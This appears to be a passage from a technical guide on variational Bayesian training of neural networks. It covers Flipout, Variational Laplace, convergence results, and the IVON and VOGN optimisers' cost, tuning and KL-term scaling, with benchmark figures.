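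Lower gradient variance mainly speeds up early training, and Lam and colleagues found that it made little difference to test results. On MNIST, local reparameterisation had much lower gradient variance than ordinary weight draws, yet test accuracy was 98.0 per cent with both. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, their extension raised the average test log-likelihood from −3.88 to −3.87, which is within the error bars, and left accuracy at 68.0 per cent. Both estimators have the same average gradient, so Lam and colleagues expect them to reach the same model given enough steps.

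### Flipout

*Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that handles convolutional and recurrent networks with less computation. All examples share one random draw of the weights' deviations from their means, but the signs of those deviations are flipped at random for each example. The flips leave the distribution of the deviations unchanged if the deviations are independent of one another and symmetric around zero, as they are for a mean-field Gaussian.

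For a layer with mean weights $\overline W$, one training step works as follows:

1. Draw a single matrix of deviations $\Delta$ for the whole batch, with $\Delta_{ij} = s_{ij}\varepsilon_{ij}$.
2. For each example, draw a random sign, +1 or −1, for every input and every output of the layer. Call these vectors of signs $u$ and $v$.
3. Multiply the deviation of the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ by $u_i v_j$.

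The computer never has to build the separate weight matrices. For an input $x$, flipping the signs of the deviations is the same as flipping the signs of the inputs before the multiplication and those of the outputs after it:

$$x\overline W + \big((x \circ u)\,\Delta\big) \circ v,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The whole batch can share the two matrix multiplications. A step takes about twice as long as one with a plain shared draw if the multiplications run one after the other, and less if they run in parallel.

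Each example on its own has the right weight distribution, so the gradient remains unbiased. The examples are still not fully independent, because they share the sizes of the deviations. Wen and colleagues separate the covariance into a part $\beta$ that comes from sharing the signs and a part $\gamma$ that comes from sharing everything else:

$$\text{shared draw: } \frac{\alpha}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}(\beta + \gamma), \qquad \text{Flipout: } \frac{\alpha}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}\gamma,$$

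where $\alpha$ is the variance for a single example. In the one-weight example, $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.02 for the spread's gradient. At a batch size of 10,000, Flipout therefore reduces the variance from 1.02 to 0.02, while fully separate draws would reduce it to 0.0002.

In real networks $\gamma$ was too small to notice. Wen and colleagues measured gradient variances in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, with batches from one example to about 8,200. With a shared draw, the variance stopped falling somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples. With Flipout it fell in proportion to $1/B$ over the whole range. Local reparameterisation gave lower variance than Flipout in the fully connected network, the only one of these networks where it applies exactly.

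In these networks, the noise on each weight had a standard deviation as large as the weight itself. With less noise, a shared draw would start to do harm only at larger batch sizes. In the one-weight example, reducing $s$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that batch size from about 100 to about 10,000 for the mean's gradient.

For ELBO training on MNIST with batches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many steps as one weight draw shared across the batch. Each step took twice as long, so training was about 1.5 times faster overall. Flipout helps less with smaller batches. Wen and colleagues also trained a character-level language model with fixed weight noise and batches of 32, and Flipout improved its test result only from 1.230 to 1.227 bits per character.

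### Variational Laplace

Another way to remove the weight noise is not to sample weights. Unlu and Aitchison use the curvature approximation to the expected loss, $L(m) + \tfrac12 \sum_j h_j s_j^2$, where $h_j$ is the curvature for weight $j$. The whole ELBO then has a closed form, so training can adjust $m$ and $s$ directly.

A direct version fails because the curvature of a neural network's loss can be negative. The part of the objective that depends on one weight's spread is $\tfrac12(h_j + 1/\tau^2)\,s_j^2 - \log s_j$. If $h_j$ is below $-1/\tau^2$, this falls without limit as $s_j$ grows, and the variance goes to infinity. Unlu and Aitchison therefore replace the curvature with the Fisher information, which they estimate from squared gradients and which cannot be negative. The objective to minimise becomes

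$$L(m) + \tfrac12 \sum_j s_j^2 \sum_b \tilde g_{b,j}^2 + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\tilde g_{b,j}$ is the gradient for weight $j$ on minibatch $b$. They compute this gradient with labels drawn from the network's own predictions in place of the true labels, so a little sampling noise remains. The middle term penalises large gradients, most strongly for the weights with the widest spread. The first term and the means' part of the KL term together make up the MAP objective.

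Minimising a squared gradient requires second derivatives. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 114.9 seconds, nearly three times as long as MAP training. The method also cannot use ReLU units, because their second derivative is zero everywhere except for an infinite spike at zero. Unlu and Aitchison used softplus, a smooth alternative, instead.

They trained an 18-layer image network with each method and several weights on the KL term. The table gives the best test NLL, with the best ECE in brackets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

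| Dataset | MAP | Sampled ELBO, mean prediction | Sampled ELBO, average of 10 draws | Variational Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 (0.058) | 0.37 (0.053) | 0.35 (0.044) | 0.23 (0.017) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.61 (0.159) | 1.29 (0.100) | 1.49 (0.026) | 1.00 (0.024) |
| SVHN | 0.24 (0.028) | 0.16 (0.012) | 0.22 (0.022) | 0.14 (0.009) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.29 (0.096) | 0.23 (0.034) | 0.29 (0.016) | 0.16 (0.010) |

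Variational Laplace had the best NLL and ECE on all four datasets, and it was 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than MAP training. The gains would probably be smaller for a well-tuned network. The MAP network reached 90.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, while Qiu and colleagues got 95.4 per cent from MAP training of an 18-layer network. The improvement over sampled ELBO training is also hard to attribute to lower noise alone, because the squared-gradient penalty only approximates the expected loss and may regularise the network differently.

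#### Stopping before the variances converge

Unlu and Aitchison's warning about the sampled method matters when reading comparisons of MAP and ELBO training. The division in Adam's update limits a parameter's movement in one step to about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001, 50,000 images and batches of 128, the limit is about 0.04 per pass through the data, or 4 in 100 passes.

This is more than enough for the means, which are small numbers. For the spreads, Unlu and Aitchison store $\log s$ and start it 3 below the logarithm of the prior's standard deviation, which makes $q$ about 5 per cent as wide as the prior. If the data do not constrain a weight, its $\log s$ has to rise by the full 3 to match the prior. It could move at most 4 before the learning rate dropped, and only if every gradient pointed the same way. Noise makes the real distance much shorter. In the example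 with 99 data points, Adam at $s = 0.05$ would make progress at only about 15 per cent of its maximum speed.

The ELBO of their sampled network was still rising after 100 passes. A network stopped at that point has variances close to their small initial values, so it is nearly a MAP network with a little added noise. If it predicts well, we learn little about ELBO training.

The remedy is to give the spreads a higher learning rate than the means. Unlu and Aitchison tried multipliers up to 30 and found that higher ones improved the ELBO but made the sampled network's test accuracy and NLL worse. Stopping early had therefore hidden underfitting that appeared with better optimisation. Variational Laplace was much less sensitive to the multiplier, perhaps because its gradients are more consistent. Unlu and Aitchison used a multiplier of 10 for both methods in their main comparison. A simple check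 is to compare the final spreads with their starting values. If the ELBO is still rising, the network needs more training.

### One sample and two objectives

Sampling has another consequence, which concerns what the network is learning as well as how fast. Däubener, Damm and Fischer (2025), in *ELBO, regularized maximum likelihood, and their common one-sample approximation*, point out that the usual one-sample estimate belongs to two objectives. One is the ELBO. The other exchanges the logarithm and the expectation:

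$$\text{ELBO: } \sum_i \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \text{exchanged: } \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_q[p(y_i \mid x_i, w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

With $S$ weight samples, the first objective averages the logarithms of $S$ probabilities, and the second takes the logarithm of their average. The two calculations are identical when $S = 1$.

The one-sample estimate is an unbiased estimate of the ELBO, but it is too low on average for the exchanged objective, because the mean of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the mean. Stochastic gradient descent follows the average gradient, so one-sample training still optimises the ELBO.

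Using more samples in ELBO training reduces the noise without changing the target. In the exchanged version it also changes the target, which moves from the ELBO at one sample towards the logarithm of the averaged prediction as $S$ grows, so the number of samples becomes part of the model's specification. *PAC$^m$-Bayes* (2020) trains networks on a multi-sample loss of this kind, and its code differs from the ELBO code only in how it combines the samples.

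Suppose two sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. The ELBO's loss is the average of 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 nats, while the exchanged loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. If both networks had assigned 0.5, both losses would be 0.69. The ELBO therefore penalises disagreement between sampled networks, while the exchanged objective depends only on their average prediction. In the gradient, the ELBO weights the two networks equally, but the exchanged objective weights each one by the probability it assigned to the correct class, so the worse network gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

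This should make predictions vary more between draws, and Däubener and Fischer (2020) found that it did when they trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with five samples per step (*Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*). With the KL term at full weight, accuracy on MNIST was 97.4 per cent for the ELBO and 97.3 per cent for the exchanged objective. On Fashion-MNIST it was 85.4 per cent for the ELBO and 86.0 per cent for the exchanged objective.

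They then tested whether uncertainty could separate test images from pictures of letters, which the networks had never seen. They measured the probability that a random letter gets a higher uncertainty score than a random test image. When the score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, the exchanged objective raised this probability from 0.932 to 0.976 on MNIST and from 0.756 to 0.814 on Fashion-MNIST. When the score was the variance between sampled predictions, the two objectives were within 0.003 of each other on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, variance was the better score for both objectives, so using it removed the exchanged objective's advantage.

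The exchanged objective also made the networks more robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Some of this gain may not be real robustness, because attackers use the network's gradient to find a harmful change, and more variation between draws makes the gradient from one draw less reliable.

Däubener and colleagues' later paper reports the same higher prediction variance, stronger detection of unfamiliar inputs and greater robustness. It also reports better performance when the model's assumptions are wrong, and argues that differences in the number of training samples explain some contradictory findings in earlier work. The exchanged objective scores the averaged prediction directly, so it is attractive when prediction is the only goal. However, maximising it does not in general bring $q$ closer to the true posterior, so it lacks the main justification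 for the ELBO.

### What convergence theory covers

Proofs that sampled ELBO training converges mostly cover posteriors with a single peak. Neural network posteriors have many peaks, so these results are a guide to how the noise scales but don't guarantee convergence in deep learning.

*Nearly Dimension-Independent Convergence of Mean-Field Black-Box Variational Inference* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of steps needed to fit a mean-field Gaussian grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights $d$, provided the curvature of the negative log posterior lies between two positive limits in every direction. If the curvature is constant, the number of steps does not depend on $d$. Earlier bounds grew with $\sqrt d$ for mean-field Gaussians and with $d$ for Gaussians with a full covariance.

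With curvatures between 1 and 3, the factor in their bound is $54 + 16\ln d$. It rises by two thirds, from 165 to 275, as the number of weights goes from a thousand to a million. The old mean-field bound would have grown by a factor of about 32. The bound also contains the total variance of the best $q$, which usually grows with $d$, so the comparison assumes a fixed accuracy per weight.

The hard part of the proof is the gradient for the spreads. Each component is the slope for one weight multiplied by that weight's random draw, so occasional extreme draws produce very large values. In a mean-field Gaussian, an extreme draw directly affects the spread of only one weight, so its influence averages out over the others. This is a reason to prefer the mean-field family when the training budget is limited, even though a full covariance could fit the posterior better.

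Their theory also favours training $s$ directly, because taking the logarithm can destroy the convexity on which the proof depends. Most software trains $\log s$ or a similar quantity to keep $s$ positive. They instead take an ordinary gradient step on the loss to get a provisional value $s$, then handle the entropy by replacing $s$ with $\tfrac12\big(s + \sqrt{s^2 + 4\eta}\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The result is always positive. With $\eta = 0.01$, a provisional value of 0.1 becomes 0.16.

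*Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) drops the requirement that the curvature be strictly positive, so the posterior may be flat in some directions. After $T$ steps the error is at most proportional to $\ln T/\sqrt T$, so halving this bound takes somewhat more than four times as many steps. The guarantee applies to the final $q$, whereas earlier results for this case covered only a weighted average of the values visited during training.

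The step size also determines whether training can reach the optimum. In the one-weight example with $s$ fixed at 0.1, the mean keeps fluctuating around its best value under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.023, and using four draws per step halves this standard deviation. MAP training on the full dataset would converge to the exact value with the same learning rate.

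Guilmeau, Hendrikx and Forbes (2026), in *Convergence of projected stochastic natural gradient variational inference*, prove a general version for natural-gradient methods, which measure step size by how much $q$ changes instead of how far the parameters move. With a fixed step size and number of samples, training quickly approaches the optimum but only reaches a region around it. Reducing the step size or increasing the number of samples during training removes the remaining error.

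## Running the optimiser and counting its cost

Early ELBO training used an ordinary optimiser to learn both the means and the spreads of $q$. Newer methods take gradient steps only on the means and calculate each weight's variance from a running estimate of the loss's curvature, so a training step takes little more compute than a step of AdamW. The total compute also depends on how many tuning runs the method needs and how many networks it averages for each prediction.

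### One step of four optimisers

AdamW computes the gradient at the current weights and makes the update described earlier. Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, computes reparameterised gradients for the mean and spread of every weight and passes both sets to an optimiser such as Adam. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues found this very slow in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019). On CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop took 800 passes through the data to train LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to 64.6 per cent validation accuracy, while Adam reached 67.7 per cent in 210 passes. The researchers could not train larger networks with Bayes by Backprop.

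They used VOGN (Variational Online Gauss–Newton) instead, a method from *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018). VOGN also computes gradients at weights drawn from $q$, but it keeps a running average $h$ of the squared gradients from individual examples. Leaving out momentum, one step is

$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\,\frac1B\sum_{i} g_i^2, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \eta\,\frac{\hat g + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N(h+\delta)}.$$

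Here $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$ in a minibatch of $B$ examples, $\hat g$ is the average of these gradients, and $\beta_2$ is slightly below one. As before, $\delta = 1/(N\tau^2)$ is the weight-decay coefficient.

The variance formula comes from the ELBO. If the average loss has curvature $h$ for some weight, the derivative of the objective with respect to $s$ is $Nhs + s/\tau^2 - 1/s$. Setting this to zero gives $s^2 = 1/(Nh + 1/\tau^2)$, the formula above. VOGN uses this formula to set $s$, so it never takes a gradient step on $s$.

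Adam squares the gradient after averaging over the minibatch, while VOGN squares each example's gradient before averaging. If two examples have gradients 3 and −1, Adam's value is $1^2 = 1$ and VOGN's is $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$. Near a minimum the gradients from different examples mostly cancel, so Adam's value is roughly $B$ times smaller and would be a poor estimate of the curvature. VOGN's value is the Gauss–Newton approximation, which is close to the true curvature when the model's predicted probabilities match the data. According to a tutorial from the Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021), this better approximation may be why VOGN can divide by $h$ itself, without taking the square root as Adam does.

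The Gauss–Newton estimate is never negative, so the variances stay positive. However, VOGN needs each example's gradient to compute it, and standard software sums the gradients over the batch during the backward pass, so recovering them takes extra work. IVON avoids this by estimating the curvature from the batch gradient.

| Method | Computes the gradient at | Source of the spread | Numbers kept per weight |
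|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Current weights | None | 3 |
| Bayes by Backprop with Adam | Weights drawn from $q$ | Its own gradient steps | 6 |
| VOGN | Weights drawn from $q$ | Squared gradients of single examples | 3 |
| IVON | Weights drawn from $q$ | Batch gradient times the perturbation | 3 |

### IVON line by line

For each weight, IVON keeps a mean $m$, a running average $g$ of the gradient and a running average $h$ of the curvature. The variance also depends on $\lambda$, the effective data size, which equals $N$ for the standard ELBO. One training step goes as follows:

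1. Draw a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon$ and set the weight to $w = m + s\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average minibatch loss at the drawn weights.
3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,\varepsilon/s$.
4. Update the average gradient, $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$.
5. Update the average curvature, $h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2\,\dfrac{(h-\hat h)^2}{h+\delta}$.
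6. Move the mean, $m \leftarrow m - \eta\,\dfrac{g + \delta m}{h+\delta}$. As in Adam, a small correction to $g$ allows for its starting value of zero.
7. Set the new spread, $s = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$.

The curvature estimate comes from the previous section's two formulas for the spread's gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon L'(w)]$ and $s\,\mathbb{E}[L''(w)]$. Dividing both by $s$ shows that $\varepsilon L'(w)/s$ has the same average as the curvature $L''(w)$. Intuitively, if the loss curves upwards, the gradient is larger when the draw falls above the mean than below it.

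A single estimate can easily be negative, but the last term in step 5 keeps the variance positive. Let $H = h + \delta$, and let $x = (1-\beta_2)(\hat h - h)/H$ be the relative change in $H$ without that term. With the term, the new value of $H$ is $H(1 + x + \tfrac12 x^2)$, which is never less than $H/2$. So the variance can at most double in one step, however extreme the estimate.

Take the earlier example with 99 data points, average loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ and prior variance 1. Let $m = 1$ and $h = 1$, which is the true curvature. With $\lambda = 99$ and $\delta = 1/99$, the spread is $s = 1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Suppose the draw is $\varepsilon = 1$, the learning rate is 0.1 and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, with no momentum:

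- The drawn weight is 1.1, and so is the gradient.
- The curvature estimate is $1.1 \times 1/0.1 = 11$.
- The average curvature rises from 1 to 1.010.
- The mean moves to $1 - 0.1 \times 1.110/1.020 = 0.891$.
- The spread shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0995.

If the draw had been $\varepsilon = -1$, the weight and gradient would both have been 0.9 and the curvature estimate would have been −9. The two estimates average 1, but each is off by 10. Over all draws, the standard deviation of a single estimate is 10.1. IVON uses the same draw for the whole minibatch, so a larger batch does little to reduce this noise.

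IVON reduces it by averaging over many steps. A typical value of $\beta_2$ is 0.99999, which averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps and would reduce the standard deviation in this example to about 0.02. But $h$ then changes slowly, and so do the variances. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and 200 passes through the data, the starting value of $h$ still makes up 46 per cent of the average at the end of training. Unlu and Aitchison's warning about variances that stay near their initial values therefore applies to IVON too, even though it takes no gradient steps on the spread.

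### Why the training memory can match Adam's

IVON stores three numbers per weight, as Adam does. It keeps the mean, the average gradient and the average curvature $h$ in place of Adam's weight, average gradient and average squared gradient. A mean-field $q$ has a mean and a spread for every weight, but IVON doesn't store the spread separately because it can compute it from $h$ when it samples weights. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares the two algorithms and finds a counterpart in Adam for nearly every line of IVON.

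Bayes by Backprop with Adam stores six numbers per weight, a mean and a spread plus two running averages for each. For a network with 125 million weights, at four bytes per number, that takes 3.0 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 for AdamW or IVON. All three methods also need memory for the current gradient.

IVON needs extra memory during a step because the program must store either the means or the perturbations while the network runs with the drawn weights. For this network, that takes another 0.5 gigabytes. The extra memory is often small compared with what backpropagation needs, under every method, to store each layer's intermediate values.

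VOGN keeps as few numbers as IVON between steps, but a naive program would store a separate gradient for every example. With 32 examples, these gradients would take 16 gigabytes. Osawa and colleagues compute the squares of these gradients without storing every gradient, so their version mainly adds computing time.

### Training time

Osawa and colleagues compared how long VOGN and Adam take per pass through the data. They trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 128 graphics processors for ImageNet.

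| Dataset and network | Adam (seconds) | VOGN (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 6.96 | 18.33 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 3.08 | 10.02 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.97 | 53.14 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 44.40 | 76.04 | 1.7 |

VOGN needed about as many passes as Adam, so these ratios also apply to total training time. Its validation accuracy was higher than Adam's on ImageNet (67.4 against 66.4 per cent) and lower with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (84.3 against 86.0 per cent).

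Osawa and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to the individual gradients. On ImageNet, they also ran a version of VOGN that computes these gradients but doesn't sample weights, and it took 63 seconds per pass. This suggests that the individual gradients account for about 19 of the extra 32 seconds, and weight sampling for most of the rest. The CIFAR-10 ratios may be higher partly because VOGN sampled several sets of weights per step there.

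IVON removes the larger of these two overheads. Shen and colleagues report the total training times below, in hours. ResNet-20 is a small image network, and GPT-2 is OpenAI's 2019 language model.

| Network | AdamW | IVON | VOGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | 15.0 | 18.5 | – |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 37.5 | 44.7 | – |

IVON took no longer than AdamW on the image network, but 23 and 19 per cent longer on the two language models. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* describes the two optimisers' runtimes for GPT-2 and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet as almost the same, and attributes the small difference to sampling. But an increase of about a fifth matters in language-model pretraining, where one run can take up most of a project's computing budget.

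The arithmetic of sampling cannot explain an overhead of that size. A forward and backward pass takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A batch of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 6,000 operations per weight, while drawing the weight and updating its curvature take perhaps a few dozen. More likely causes are moving millions of numbers in and out of memory and code that is less optimised than AdamW's. If so, better software could reduce the overhead.

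The GPT-2 runs are the largest test of ELBO training from scratch so far. *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, a blog post by the optimiser's developers, Team Approx-Bayes, describes three models with up to 773 million weights, trained with 49.2 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. IVON matched or slightly beat AdamW on validation data, a strong result for a method that had rarely worked at this scale. But AdamW could have taken about 20 per cent more steps in the same time, so a comparison at equal time would be less favourable to IVON.

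#### Fine-tuning larger models

Later work has applied IVON to models with billions of weights, but only to fine-tune them, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, a rank-8 correction has 49,152 trainable numbers, compared with 9.4 million in the matrix itself.

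IVON then has far fewer weights to sample. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) timed the fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta language model with about three billion weights, on one consumer graphics card. The forward pass, loss and backward pass took 167.0 milliseconds per step. Sampling took 1.0 millisecond and the optimiser update 0.5, together less than 1 per cent of the step. AdamW's update also takes time, so the extra time IVON needs compared with AdamW is smaller still.

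Chen (2026), who is not one of IVON's developers, also reports an overhead of about 1 per cent in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*. The study fine-tuned the multimodal model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Averaged over ten random seeds, accuracy was 81.0 per cent for IVON's mean prediction and 80.5 per cent for AdamW. These results support IVON as a fine-tuning method with little overhead, but we cannot infer from them how much time it would add to pretraining a model of that size.

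### Tuning

An overhead of 20 per cent per run matters less than having to repeat the run several times to find good settings. AdamW needs a learning rate, a weight-decay coefficient and two averaging rates, and IVON needs all of these plus $\lambda$ and the initial curvature $h_0$. Learning rates do not carry over between the two optimisers, because IVON divides by curvature and AdamW divides by gradient size. Chen used 0.03 for IVON and 0.00005 for AdamW.

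#### The initial curvature

Whether training works can depend on the initial curvature, $h_0$. On CIFAR-10, different values of $h_0$ have given accuracies from 9.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 92.7 per cent.

A small $h_0$ can ruin a run because, by the variance formula, it makes the initial noise large. With 50,000 images and negligible weight decay, $h_0 = 1$ gives an initial spread of 0.0045, and $h_0 = 0.001$ gives 0.14. Weights in a layer with 576 inputs per unit commonly start at a size of about 0.06, so the noise at $h_0 = 0.001$ would be more than twice as large as the weights. Because $h$ changes slowly, this could remain so for thousands of steps.

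Chen gives 0.001 to 1 as the usual range for $h_0$ and suggests choosing a value based on the scale of the gradients. Chen's runs used 0.001 and a $\lambda$ of ten million, although there were only about 8,100 training questions. This made the initial spread 0.01, whereas setting $\lambda$ to the number of questions would have made it 0.35. Chen also set the weight decay to zero, which corresponds to an infinitely wide prior. These settings work well in practice, but they no longer give the standard ELBO solution for any proper prior.

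Osawa and colleagues set VOGN's initial $h$ to the average of the squared gradients on the first minibatch, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. They start with the settings that work for Adam, tune a version without sampling until it performs as well as Adam, then switch on sampling and adjust the prior width and the number of draws. They also add a constant to $h$ to limit both the noise and the step size. This makes the search more orderly but requires a series of runs before the final one.

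#### A difficult case on a small network

Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, had much more trouble with IVON. They fitted a curve to 200 data points using a network with 83 weights, and tried 160 combinations of learning rate, $\beta_2$ and $\delta$. After 500 passes, only 26 combinations had a training NLL below 1.0, and all 26 used a $\delta$ of at least 0.1. The best combination then diverged on 14 of 20 new datasets.

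Herbrich and colleagues propose a rival method that needs no learning rate, so they had a reason to stress this weakness. Their setup also put IVON at a disadvantage. They used all the data at every step, so 500 passes gave only 500 updates. The best combination had a $\beta_2$ of 0.9999, which leaves 95 per cent of the initial curvature in the average after 500 updates, so IVON had almost no time to learn its variances. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.9, the average would have adapted quickly but covered only about ten noisy estimates.

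The learning rate of 0.6 may have been another cause. Herbrich and colleagues selected it on one dataset, and a search for the lowest training loss can easily lead to a rate close to the point of instability. AdamW was also sensitive to the learning rate, diverging at 1.0 and converging slowly at 0.01. Still, a failure rate of 70 per cent after a search of 160 combinations is a serious warning for anyone planning to use IVON on a small problem without minibatches.

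#### Batch normalisation

Osawa and colleagues report that earlier researchers found Noisy Adam, a close relative of VOGN, unstable with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using their mean and variance over the minibatch. One plausible difficulty is that batch normalisation records running averages of these statistics while the weights are noisy, so the averages may not match the layer's values when mean prediction uses the weights without noise.

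Variational training can work with batch normalisation. VOGN trained well with it and converged faster. Osawa and colleagues did not apply weight decay to the normalisation layers' own parameters or learn a distribution over them, so only the remaining weights were random. IVON has also trained the standard ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation layers, on ImageNet.

#### Whether the optimisers find equally good networks

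Even a stable run may produce a network that generalises differently. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained six-layer transformers from scratch on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. They gave each network worked examples of a rule such as $z = ax + by$, from which it had to infer the hidden coefficients $a$ and $b$. They varied the number of training rules from 32 to 512 and the share of inputs used for training from 30 to 80 per cent, with four random seeds for each combination.

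With 256 or more training rules, IVON and MAP training both handled new rules well on familiar inputs. When both the rules and the inputs were new, IVON did well only with the largest shares of training data, while MAP training succeeded across a wider range of settings. The MAP networks had a Gaussian added to their last layer after training, so the optimiser was not the only difference between the two methods. Qchohi and Rossi describe IVON as needing a similar amount of computation to Adam, but IVON would take more resources overall for a user who had to add training data to get the same accuracy.

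### Storage and prediction

A trained MAP network needs one stored number per weight. A network trained on the ELBO also needs only one if it is used just for mean predictions, because the variances can be deleted. Posterior averaging needs the variances too, which raises the stored size of the 355-million-weight GPT-2 model from 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes. The program can draw networks from the stored means and variances as needed, whereas saving 64 networks would take 91 gigabytes. With LoRA, the extra storage hardly matters because only the small correction matrices have variances.

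The difference in computation between the two objectives can be largest at prediction time. Averaging over 64 posterior draws takes 64 forward passes instead of one. The draws are independent, so splitting them across several processors shortens the wait, but the total computation stays the same.

Prediction can soon use more computation than training. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so training on 50,000 images for 200 epochs takes about as much computation as 30 million forward passes. With 64 draws of the weights per prediction, a deployed network uses that much after about 470,000 predictions. A user who expects to make that many predictions should care more about the number of draws than about a 20 per cent difference in training time.

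Averaging only a few draws saves computation, but Chen found that averaging four or fewer could give lower accuracy than predicting with the mean network. Each drawn network is usually a little worse than the mean network, and averaging so few may not make up for that. Chen's main results use eight draws, and those of Cong and colleagues use ten.

Posterior averaging can add almost no computation when the application already generates many answers. For mathematical word problems, Cong and colleagues generated 32 answers per question and took a majority vote. All 32 came from one network with AdamW, whereas with IVON they drew four networks and generated eight answers from each. The only extra work was drawing the four sets of LoRA weights.

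## Weighting the data against the prior

The standard ELBO fixes how much the training data count against the prior, but many practitioners change that balance. They do so through the effective data size $\lambda$, which multiplies the average loss $\bar L(w) = L(w)/N$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[\bar L(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

With $\lambda = N$ this is the negative ELBO. With $\lambda = 2N$, every example counts as if it had appeared twice. Many papers use the temperature $T = N/\lambda$ instead and multiply the KL term by it. A cold posterior has $T < 1$, which means $\lambda > N$.

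MAP training does not need a separate $\lambda$, because doubling the weight of the data against a Gaussian penalty has the same effect as doubling the prior variance, which the weight-decay coefficient already sets. In ELBO training, $\lambda$ and the prior variance have different effects, because $\lambda$ also controls how narrow $q$ becomes.

### Scaling the KL term in a minibatch

The average loss on a minibatch estimates the average loss on the whole dataset, so the KL term added to it should have the coefficient $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, whatever the batch size. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to the log prior. If the program sums the losses over a batch of $B$ examples instead of averaging them, the coefficient is $B/N$, or one over the number of batches.

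Mistakes usually come from mixing these two conventions. The table gives the $\lambda$ that results with 50,000 examples and batches of 128.

| What the program minimises | Resulting $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Average loss + KL / number of examples (correct) | 50,000 |
| Summed loss + KL / number of batches (correct) | 50,000 |
| Average loss + KL / number of batches | 391 |
| Average loss + KL | 1 |
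| Summed loss + KL / number of examples | 6,400,000 |

When $\lambda$ is too small, the network usually learns nothing. On CIFAR-10, the KL budget is at most $\lambda \ln 10$ nats. With $\lambda = 391$, that is 900 nats, which is enough to narrow about 500 weights to a tenth of the prior's width, while $\lambda = 1$ allows only one weight to be narrowed that much.

A $\lambda$ that is too large is harder to notice, because the network trains well. For weights that the data determine, a $\lambda$ 128 times too large makes the standard deviations about 11 times too small. Posterior averaging then gives nearly the same predictions as the mean network, and a user may wrongly conclude that ELBO training has no benefit.

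In MAP training, adding the full penalty to the average loss divides the prior variance by $N$. A grid search over the weight-decay coefficient corrects this without anyone noticing the mistake. Similar mistakes have reached published Bayesian work. Wenzel and colleagues list two earlier samplers that accidentally ran at temperatures below 1, one at $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or 0.0045.

### Introducing the KL term gradually

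Some practitioners multiply the KL term by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 early in training, which is called KL annealing or warm-up. If the factor rises linearly over 20 passes through the data, $\lambda$ is $20N$ after the first pass, $2N$ after the tenth and $N$ from the twentieth onwards.

Warm-up keeps the weight on the KL term small at first, so that hidden units have time to become useful before the term takes full effect. Early in training the means fit the data badly, so precise weights barely improve the fit, while a full-strength KL term already pushes every spread towards the prior's. The resulting noise can hide the signal that the means need to improve. A hidden unit whose output weight has shrunk almost to zero also passes almost no gradient back to its incoming weights, so it may never recover.

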